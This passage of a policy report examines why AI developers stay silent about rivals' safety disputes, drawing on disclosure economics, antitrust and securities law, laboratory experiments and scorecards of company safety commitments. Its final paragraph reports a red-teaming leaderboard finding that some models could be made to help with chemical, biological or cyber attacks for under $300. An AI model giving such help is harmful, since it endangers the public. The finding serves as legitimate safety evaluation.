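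Uncertainty about which audience will matter does not produce this result by itself. If the companies cared only about the average, companies 4 and 5 would disclose first, then 3, then 2, and silence would unravel as before.

The silent companies include company 5, which does not consent to the government's demands, and companies 1 and 2, which do not support resisting them. So in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, rivals that strongly agreed with Anthropic and rivals that strongly disagreed could both have had reason to say nothing.

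Bond and Zeng also find that silence becomes more likely as firms become more risk-averse. A developer that depends on one large government customer should therefore be more likely to stay silent than one with many small customers, and the government's punishment of Anthropic for holding to its limits may have made every developer more cautious. Silence becomes less likely when the audience is risk-averse. For instance, hospitals and banks that need to know what a supplier will permit may pay less to one that won't tell them.

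As evidence, Bond and Zeng cite findings that top business schools are the least likely to publicize their rankings and middle-ranked schools the most likely, and that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene grades. These findings only weakly support their explanation, because hardly anyone prefers a low-ranked school or a dirty restaurant. The best schools and restaurants may not need to advertise because their reputations are already good. A well-regarded AI company could likewise be silent because it thinks people already know where it stands.

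### Precedent and lawsuits

A company may also withhold good news because publishing it would lead people to expect more next time. Jin and her colleagues describe a model by Grubb in which a firm does this because disclosure now would make a later silence harder to explain. Suppose a developer would gain 1 by publishing a good test result now, but would then lose 4 if its next result were bad and it hid that one. If the chance of a bad result is 30%, the expected loss is 1.2, which is more than the gain, so the developer publishes neither result.

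If a company defends one competitor against the government, people may read something into its silence when the government threatens another. A company can avoid this by never commenting on rivals. If it has kept to that policy for years, its silence in any one dispute reveals almost nothing about that dispute.

Lawsuits discourage disclosure too. Jin and her colleagues cite Marinovic and Varas, who model a drug company that stays silent about possible health risks for fear of litigation. If an AI developer publishes evidence that its model can be dangerous, a future plaintiff may use that evidence against it. But the developer may also be sued for failing to warn people if it publishes nothing, so fear of litigation is not always a reason to stay silent.

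### Antitrust law

AI companies have a more specific legal reason to be careful about endorsing one another's safety plans. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"). They condemn a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into that category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

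Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety defense where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, and triple damages if the company lost.

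A developer can legally pause on its own, adopt the same red line as a rival for its own reasons, say in public that the rival is right, and ask for regulation. Even the plaintiffs in the slowdown case accept much of this. The Associated Press reported that they do not object to a company deciding for itself to slow down, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. According to Felstead, the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

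Public agreement with a rival can look like an agreement between the two companies. Stan pointed out that the plaintiffs treat an essay by Amodei as an offer and Altman's public response as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. These are allegations about a proposal to slow down together, backed up by OpenAI's statement that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. A company that merely praised a rival for refusing to assist mass surveillance would run much less risk. The suit also can't explain anyone's silence in the Pentagon dispute that spring, because it wasn't filed until September 18.

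Antitrust worries predate the suit, however. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers discourage collaboration because of antitrust risk. These accounts are hard to check, and a company that did not want to cooperate anyway could use legal risk as an excuse. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than people assume.

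The legal risk also depends on how the companies cooperate. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the risk is higher, because one company's failed test holds back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. Verification and penalties for cheating would make such a pact more likely to last, but they would also help prove in court that it existed. In the assurance game, companies need evidence that their rivals will commit, and a judge may treat that same evidence as a sign of collusion.

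Several members of Congress tried to create an exemption in 2026. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that included one. Senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one point (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026).

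The bill would let companies share information about certain dangers, including foreign theft of models, help with biological or cyber weapons, and the loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restrictions. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to make the dangers worse overall.

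The exemption's list of dangers does not include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and its part on sharing information does not permit boycotts, so it would probably do little to protect developers that jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon. It would also keep developers' notices to the Justice Department from the public. Two developers could lawfully agree to hold back their models without outsiders knowing, so a company that said nothing about a slowdown might already be taking part in one.

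The Trump administration has been cool toward an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reflects the same suspicion, that the companies want to keep competitors out. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

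Official antitrust guidance may be easier to get than an exemption. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which were nearly 24 years old, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC says the two agencies have since asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including information sharing. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. A developer that could get such a letter quickly would find it harder to blame antitrust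 law for its silence.

### Share offerings

A company preparing to sell shares to the public also faces legal limits on what it can say. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, it may not offer the shares until it has filed a registration statement, a long document on its business, finances and risks. From then until regulators clear the sale, it may generally make written offers only through a prospectus that meets legal requirements. Regulators define an offer broadly, so an interview that raises interest in the company can count as one even if nobody mentions the shares. A violation can delay the sale or oblige the company to buy shares back from investors.

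Lawyers call this the quiet period, but the rules are less strict than the name suggests. A company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives its customers, argue its case in court, and answer questions from officials. The rules don't bar it from opposing a government demand or commenting on a rival's policy, although a cautious lawyer might worry that an interview about the company's principles would look like promotion. Google had this problem in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's share sale. Google then added the interview to its prospectus.

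The quiet period restricts the company selling shares and those helping to sell them, so it cannot explain why a rival with no offering planned says nothing. It also did not keep Anthropic from speaking about safety, since Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown about two months before the company's shares began trading. A registration statement has to describe serious risks to the business, so it may contain information about a dispute that the company will not discuss with reporters.

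Publicly traded companies have another reason for caution. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal rule against securities fraud lets investors sue over a half-truth but not over pure silence. Lawyers for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon may therefore prefer saying nothing about a safety dispute to making an incomplete statement. They would have much the same preference whatever the executives thought about the dispute.

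### How much silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an observer should infer from a rival's silence:

P(agrees, given silence) = P(agrees) × P(silent if it agrees) ÷ P(silent)

P(silent) is the overall chance of silence, counting both the case in which the rival agrees and the case in which it does not.

Suppose an observer is initially 50% sure that a rival agrees with Anthropic, and that 60% of companies that agree would stay silent, compared with 90% of those that don't. The chance of silence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 75%. The chance that the rival agrees and is silent is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Dividing 30% by 75% gives 40%, so the rival's silence lowers the observer's belief by only ten percentage points.

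If only 10% of companies that agree would stay silent, the same calculation gives a 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%, chance that a silent company agrees. Silence is then strong evidence of disagreement, because 90% of companies that agree would have said so. Unraveling is the extreme case, in which every company with good news speaks, so silence proves that a company has none.

How much silence reveals depends on the ratio between the two rates of silence, which is 60 to 90 in the first case and 10 to 90 in the second. A policy of never commenting, or legal advice that applies whatever a company thinks, brings the rates closer together and makes silence less informative. A danger that threatens only one side can reverse the inference. If the government punishes companies that side with Anthropic and rewards those that side against it, perhaps 95% of the companies that agree with Anthropic would be silent,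 and only 80% of those that don't. An observer who was 50% confident that a rival agrees should then become 54% confident if the rival stays silent.

Nobody knows these rates for real AI companies, but an observer can estimate them by checking whether a company usually comments on its rivals' disputes, whether anyone asked it about this one, and whether it was free to answer. Without such an estimate, the observer has no basis for treating the silence as strong evidence.

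Silence from several companies is much stronger evidence than silence from one only if they decided independently. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that all of Anthropic's rivals agree with it or that none do, and that the rates of silence are again 60% for companies that agree and 90% for those that don't. If five rivals stay silent and each decided independently, the observer's belief that they agree should fall from 50% to about 12%. If all five followed the same legal advice, or each was waiting for another to speak first, their silence is only slightly stronger evidence than one company's, and the belief should fall only to close to 40%.

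## Experiments on reading silence and following a leader

Laboratory experiments can measure how well people interpret silence because the experimenter, unlike anyone observing a silent AI company, can check what was withheld. In other experiments, one person acts first and the experimenter records whether the rest do the same.

### Guessing a hidden number

Jin and colleagues tested the unraveling argument on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired every sender with a random receiver and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could reveal the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses and senders earned more for higher ones, so a sender with a low number wanted the receiver to guess too high. Everyone knew these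 rules.

With complete unraveling, every sender with a number of 2 or higher would have revealed it, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. Some participants were not told the result of each round, while others saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
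|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average when senders were silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers treated silence as a bad sign and guessed well below 3, the average of all the numbers. But they were still too trusting, and without feedback their guesses were about half a point too high. Senders anticipated this. Those in fixed roles later estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, which was almost exactly right. Senders with a 2 could therefore gain by staying silent, and more than half of them stayed silent.

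The receivers were wrong partly because they underestimated how often senders revealed their numbers. Receivers without feedback thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had revealed it, but about 42% had. They therefore assumed that more of the silent senders had middling numbers than actually did.

Feedback nearly eliminated the error, but only after repeated rounds. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 2.19 after a silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

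Two other remedies did not work. Jin and her colleagues had some participants play once more for ten times the money, raising the reward for a perfect guess from 44 cents to $4.40. Receivers still fell about 9% short of the best earnings they could have expected, compared with about 10% before. Other participants saw how often all the senders in their session had revealed each number, and their guesses did not significantly improve either. People seem to have learned from seeing their own mistakes one at a time, and hardly at all from statistics about the senders as a group.

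A receiver who took the unraveling argument literally and always guessed 1 would also have done badly. About half of the silent senders had a 1, but a third had a 2 and a sixth had a 3 or more. In all three groups, a guess of 1 would have been further below the true average than the receivers' actual guesses were above it.

### Films that critics could not see

Moviegoers seem to make the same mistake, in a setting where the sender has much more at stake. Studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it, a practice called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10 to 30% more revenue at the American box office. Audiences also tended to be disappointed in these films, which is consistent with their having expected something better.

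*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), a companion paper by the three researchers, summarizes the data, which cover films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Critics reviewed the withheld films after they opened, so the researchers could compare them with other films that had similar reviews, budgets, advertising and numbers of theaters. Withheld films averaged about 32 points lower than the rest on a scale from 0 to 100 that ranks films by their reviews. A moviegoer who noticed that a film had no reviews therefore had good reason to expect the film to be poor.

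The extra revenue was small from 2000 to 2005 and could have been due to chance. It was larger and statistically clear from 2006 to 2009. Over the same period, the share of films that studios withheld rose from about 6% to 18%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning to take advantage of trusting audiences. For an average withheld film, which took in $25 million, their estimates imply a gain of $1.5 million to $8.75 million.

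These figures do not prove that withholding a film from critics caused the extra revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold, and may choose those whose audiences pay little attention to critics. Horror and suspense films, for instance, were more common among the withheld films. Brown and colleagues doubt that a critically acclaimed film would earn more if its studio withheld it. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, offers some evidence that trusting audiences account for at least part of the extra revenue. It reported a 15% gain at the American box office but none in foreign markets or DVD sales, where reviews would usually have been available.

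If audiences are this forgiving, we would expect studios to have withheld more films than they did. A few senders in the experiment also revealed a 1, which could not have helped them. Some organizations may disclose out of habit, or because they overestimate how suspicious their audience is. An AI company's decision to publish bad results is therefore not always based on a calculation of how much silence would hurt it.

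### How far people follow a leader

Experiments on leadership mostly use a public goods game. In a common version, four people each get 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A person who contributes one token therefore loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Everyone finishes with 20 tokens if nobody contributes, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything. If one person contributes all 20 and the others contribute nothing, that person finishes with 8 and the others with 28 each.

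For people who care only about their own earnings, this game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, and nobody should contribute. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked participants how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Conditional cooperators face something closer to an assurance game, so a leader who visibly contributes first might persuade them to contribute too, but would have no effect on free riders.

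Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* by having one member of each group contribute before the others. The following details come from *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021), a statistical review of 14 such experiments. Groups of four played 16 rounds, with 25 tokens per person in each round and the same return of 0.4. Groups without a leader contributed 40% of their tokens. In groups with a fixed leader, the leader contributed 61% and the followers about half.

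In each round, a member of a leaderless group earned 31.0 tokens on average, a follower earned 33.6, and a leader earned 30.7. Only the followers benefited from having a leader, and the leader did slightly worse than if nobody had led, a result researchers call the leader's curse.

Across all 14 experiments, leaders contributed 60% of their tokens on average and followers 48%. In the eleven experiments that also had groups without a leader, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. When a leader gave ten percentage points more, followers gave about seven more, so a leader who gave little also lowered followers' contributions.

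Leadership did not raise contributions in every experiment. In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner, 2014), 96 students in Germany played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Groups with a leader contributed an average of 9.6 of their 20 tokens and groups without one contributed 10.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Followers gave 1.6 tokens less than their leader on average, and leaders cut their contributions as the game went on.

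Gächter and Renner also asked followers what they expected the other followers to give. In the first round, these expectations rose with the leader's contribution. In later rounds, an extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token from the other followers in the previous round raised it by 0.52. A leader who started by giving little therefore found it hard to raise contributions later, because followers had already seen each other give little.

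Group size mattered too. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader adds about 17 percentage points to contributions in a group of three and almost nothing in a group of six. But the larger groups already contributed a lot without a leader, so they had less room to improve.

Contributions rose further when Güth and colleagues gave the leader the power to exclude members from the group. When groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority managed to, even though groups with leaders earned much more.

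### When an example carries information

People may copy a leader out of fairness, or because they think the leader knows something they do not. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated these reasons in an experiment with 192 students in Nottingham. Each player in a pair could take 40 pence or contribute. A contribution paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 60 pence, even a selfish player did better by contributing. At 30 pence, a contributor lost 10 pence but the pair gained 20, so this was where leadership could make a difference.

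In some sessions only the leader knew the value of a contribution, and in others both players did. The follower saw the leader's choice in half of the sessions of each kind. The table gives the share of players who contributed when the value was 30 pence:

| Who knew the value | Leader's choice | Leaders who contributed | Followers who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | Hidden | 15% | 29% |
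| Only the leader | Visible | 75% | 64% |
| Both players | Hidden | 16% | 27% |
| Both players | Visible | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the value, followers copied a contribution 81% of the time and a refusal 92% of the time. Total contributions were about 50% higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. Leaders also earned more, averaging £11.70 over the session instead of £10.10.

When both players knew that a contribution was worth 30 pence, only a third of followers copied a leader who contributed, and none contributed when the leader did not. Most leaders did not contribute, so making their choices visible reduced followers' contributions, although overall contributions did not change significantly. Potters and colleagues conclude that leadership worked in their experiment mainly because it conveyed information, and that fairness had little effect.

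A follower who copied a leader's contribution gained 20 pence if the value was 60 but lost 10 pence if it was 30, and could not tell which it was. Leaders had a reason to contribute in both cases because they benefited when the follower joined in. Followers therefore had some reason to suspect leaders' motives, although copying still earned them money on average. An AI company might likewise wonder whether a rival's warning reflects what the rival's tests found or how much the rival would gain if others slowed down.

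### From students to AI companies

People who watch AI companies rarely get the quick, repeated feedback that corrected the receivers' guesses. After Google declined to comment on its Pentagon talks, the public waited about three months to learn the outcome, and many silences are never explained. Ordinary customers may therefore keep giving too much credit to companies that leave out information they could easily provide, such as a safety framework. They will not necessarily be more careful because the subject is important, since receivers did no better when ten times as much money was at stake. But an experiment with $4.40 at stake is a poor guide to how governments or large businesses would act with billions of dollars at risk, because they could hire experts to investigate.

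Expert critics could make the opposite mistake. Someone who knows the unraveling argument may assume that a silent company has the worst possible record or opinion. The argument should have worked best in the experiment, where receivers knew that every sender had a number, could reveal it for free and would rather have a 5 than a 1. Yet half of the silent senders had something better than a 1. Withheld films were worse than average, but the typical one still had better reviews than about a fifth of all films. Assuming the worst is even riskier in a dispute over military use, where companies have more reasons to keep quiet. Neither study tested expert critics, so the idea that they read too much into silence is a guess. But they get as little feedback as anyone else and may never find out that they wrongly accused a silent company.

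The AI industry resembles the small groups in which leaders had the most influence in the leadership experiments, because only a few companies matter. AI companies also deal with each other for years, as the fixed groups did for ten or more rounds. If they behave like Gächter and Renner's followers, they will watch their other rivals more closely than they watch the leader. A company making a new promise to pause would then have to counter the example of the four developers that have already weakened their own promises.

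One holdout can do much more damage among AI companies than in a public goods game. In a four-person game, three people's contributions still pay out in full when the fourth person refuses. But if four developers pause and a fifth goes on building a dangerous model, the fifth could cause the disaster the others paused to prevent, and could also take their customers. The leaders in Güth and colleagues' experiment ended up only about 1% poorer than people in leaderless groups, whereas a developer that holds back alone could lose its place in the market. The free riders in the laboratory were also individuals spending their own money, so their share among students is no guide to how many companies would refuse.

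Another difference is that senders in the experiments could not lie about their numbers. Followers saw exactly what the leader had contributed, and the leader could not take it back. A company can break a pledge, reinterpret it or quietly drop it, so the experiments are better evidence about actions that rivals can see, such as a delayed launch or a refused contract, than about promises.

Even a visible action may not persuade rivals if they learn nothing new from it. Frontier developers run their own tests and may already have a view of the danger, so they are more like the players who both knew what a contribution was worth. They usually know less about what a safeguard will cost, because that depends on how customers and officials react, but they can learn this by watching the first company to adopt it. If customers stay, rivals may follow. But when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract,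 its rivals learned how expensive a refusal could be, which may have discouraged even those that agreed with it.

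## Scorecards that compare the companies' promises and conduct

People who want to know whether an AI company keeps its promises must rely mostly on what it publishes. A scorecard collects that material and grades several companies against one list of indicators. The grades depend heavily on how the scorers treat indicators for which they find no information.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

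- attack their own models in search of flaws, with outside help (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
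- use AI on problems such as disease and climate change

The White House created no way of checking whether they did any of this.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were so vague, and the whole team decided those scores.

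OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had given the government non-public information about their models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points in the first figure and full marks in the second. With only 16 companies, one changed judgment can noticeably move an average.

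### Influence or selection

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. A reader might conclude that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

These two results largely overlap, because the Forum's six members were all among the seven early signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later signers. Inflection is only one company, and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in 2024, but its score does not support the idea that signing early improves conduct.

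The case that the Forum has some influence is better. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep their commitments. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the four founders and scored lower than all of them. We would expect this if membership improves conduct over time, but also if the companies that cared most about safety founded the Forum.

Membership by itself also earned a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a group that circulates information about risks. Without these two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has some other cause.

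Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it signed. Much of the gap is therefore more likely due to the companies' existing practices than to signing, but testing this would require scoring their earlier documents on the same indicators and checking which companies improved after they signed.

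### When the scorers find nothing

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no public document showing that it had done what it promised. They acknowledge that a company may comply without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

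Apple met four of the 30 indicators. On 12 others, the researchers found something relevant that fell short, such as a reward program for reporting bugs that did not cover AI. On the remaining 14, they found no relevant evidence. If those 14 are left out instead of counted as failures, Apple's score is 4 out of 16, or 25%, instead of 13%. The same change affects other companies differently:

| | Apple | Adobe | Cohere |
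|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators met | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Indicators with no evidence | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Score if missing evidence counts as failure | 13% | 37% | 43% |
| Score if those indicators are left out | 25% | 55% | 54% |
| Score if the company secretly met them all | 60% | 70% | 63% |

Leaving out the undocumented indicators puts Adobe slightly ahead of Cohere. The last row gives the highest score each company could deserve if the researchers judged the documented indicators correctly. Even with that score, Apple would be behind Amazon and Meta, which earned their 67% from public documents alone. Apple's low rank relative to them therefore does not depend on how the researchers treated missing evidence, but Adobe's does.

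Always leaving out gaps would be too generous, because a company could publish its one success, hide everything else and score 100%. Scoring gaps as zero gives companies a reason to publish, but it also assumes the worst of every silent company, which was often wrong in Jin and colleagues' experiment. A zero may therefore be a reasonable penalty for secrecy but a poor estimate of what the company does.

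The researchers scored missing products more leniently than missing documents. A company whose main model did not produce sound or images automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content. Anthropic and Cohere both got their four points this way. Without them, Anthropic's score would be 77% instead of 80%. Leaving out both those four indicators and the undocumented ones would lower Cohere's score to 45%, well below Adobe's 55%.

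A point can also hide conduct that works against the promise, because the researchers gave companies credit for useful steps even when the same companies did contradictory things elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, though the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

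### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators and let them decide how much each mattered. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who used only what companies had published, the experts also had news reports, lawsuits, test results and the companies' answers to a survey.

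| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C or C+ | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

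The highest possible score is 4.3. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It left the survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, and reviewers criticized it over reports that people had used its Grok models to produce sexual images of children. The institute had also added indicators for serious safety incidents and military use since the winter, so a lower grade may partly reflect tougher criteria and does not prove that a company became less careful in those six months.

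The institute campaigns on AI risk. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. At least two of the reviewers are also campaigners. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and the reviewers chose their own weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much any of this affected the results.

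The index has no fixed rule for missing evidence. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights, so the institute did not grade them on it, and their silence did not affect their scores. Wang and colleagues gave ten or eleven companies zero for model weight security, which lowered their scores.

On other subjects, each reviewer had to decide how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat employees who report safety problems. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies received an F for governance. Meta, which had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, received a D+, although reviewers criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Under this kind of grading, a company with a written policy and a bad record can get a higher grade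 than one the reviewers know almost nothing about.

The survey gives companies a chance to fill such gaps, but an honest answer can expose a weakness. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute then told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. OpenAI's rivals may have acted the same way or worse, but they gave the reviewers less to criticize. If this happens often, companies will learn to answer such questions vaguely.

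### Signing, partly signing and refusing

Scorers also have to decide how to treat a missing signature, and they can compare several cases from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

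By September 2026, the companies had responded in four ways:

| Response | Companies | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and 15 others | None needed |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | The other parts harm innovation and go too far on copyright |
| Refused openly | Meta | The code is too restrictive |
| Took no public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None given |

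xAI's partial signature separates its view of safety rules from its view of the rest. In the statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation." A scorecard that recorded only full signatures would put xAI in the same category as Meta, which rejected the safety chapter along with everything else.

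Meta refused to sign the code and said it set Europe "down the wrong path," according to TechInformed. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and, like other companies that do not sign, must show in other ways that it does. A year later, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted a separate European code on the transparency of AI-generated content.

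The three Chinese developers might object to the code, or they might see little to gain from it. Treating their silence as a refusal would assume an opinion they have not expressed.

A signature is also weak evidence of commitment, because companies had practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. A company that must obey the law anyway may sign because that is the easiest way to comply. Signing the safety chapter commits a small firm with no advanced model to almost nothing.

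The signatures do not match the index grades well. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and received an F. Signatures on the 2024 Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks match the grades no better. Of the four companies in the index without a published framework, Z.ai and Mistral had signed the pledge, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not. In the area that covers these frameworks, one signer and one non-signer got a D-, and the other two got an F.

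Companies can also leave a list with little notice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 first signatories, but the Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026. Accexible, for example, was on the list in April but not in September. A company might drop off the list because it changed its mind, closed or stopped making models, so the shorter list does not show that support for the code has fallen.

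The rules behind the code became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had explained how its practices fit the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the code in full and had the two highest grades in the index, but this evidently did not prevent incidents serious enough to concern a regulator.

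### Testing the models

Several newer scorecards avoid the problem of missing documents by testing the models themselves. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300.

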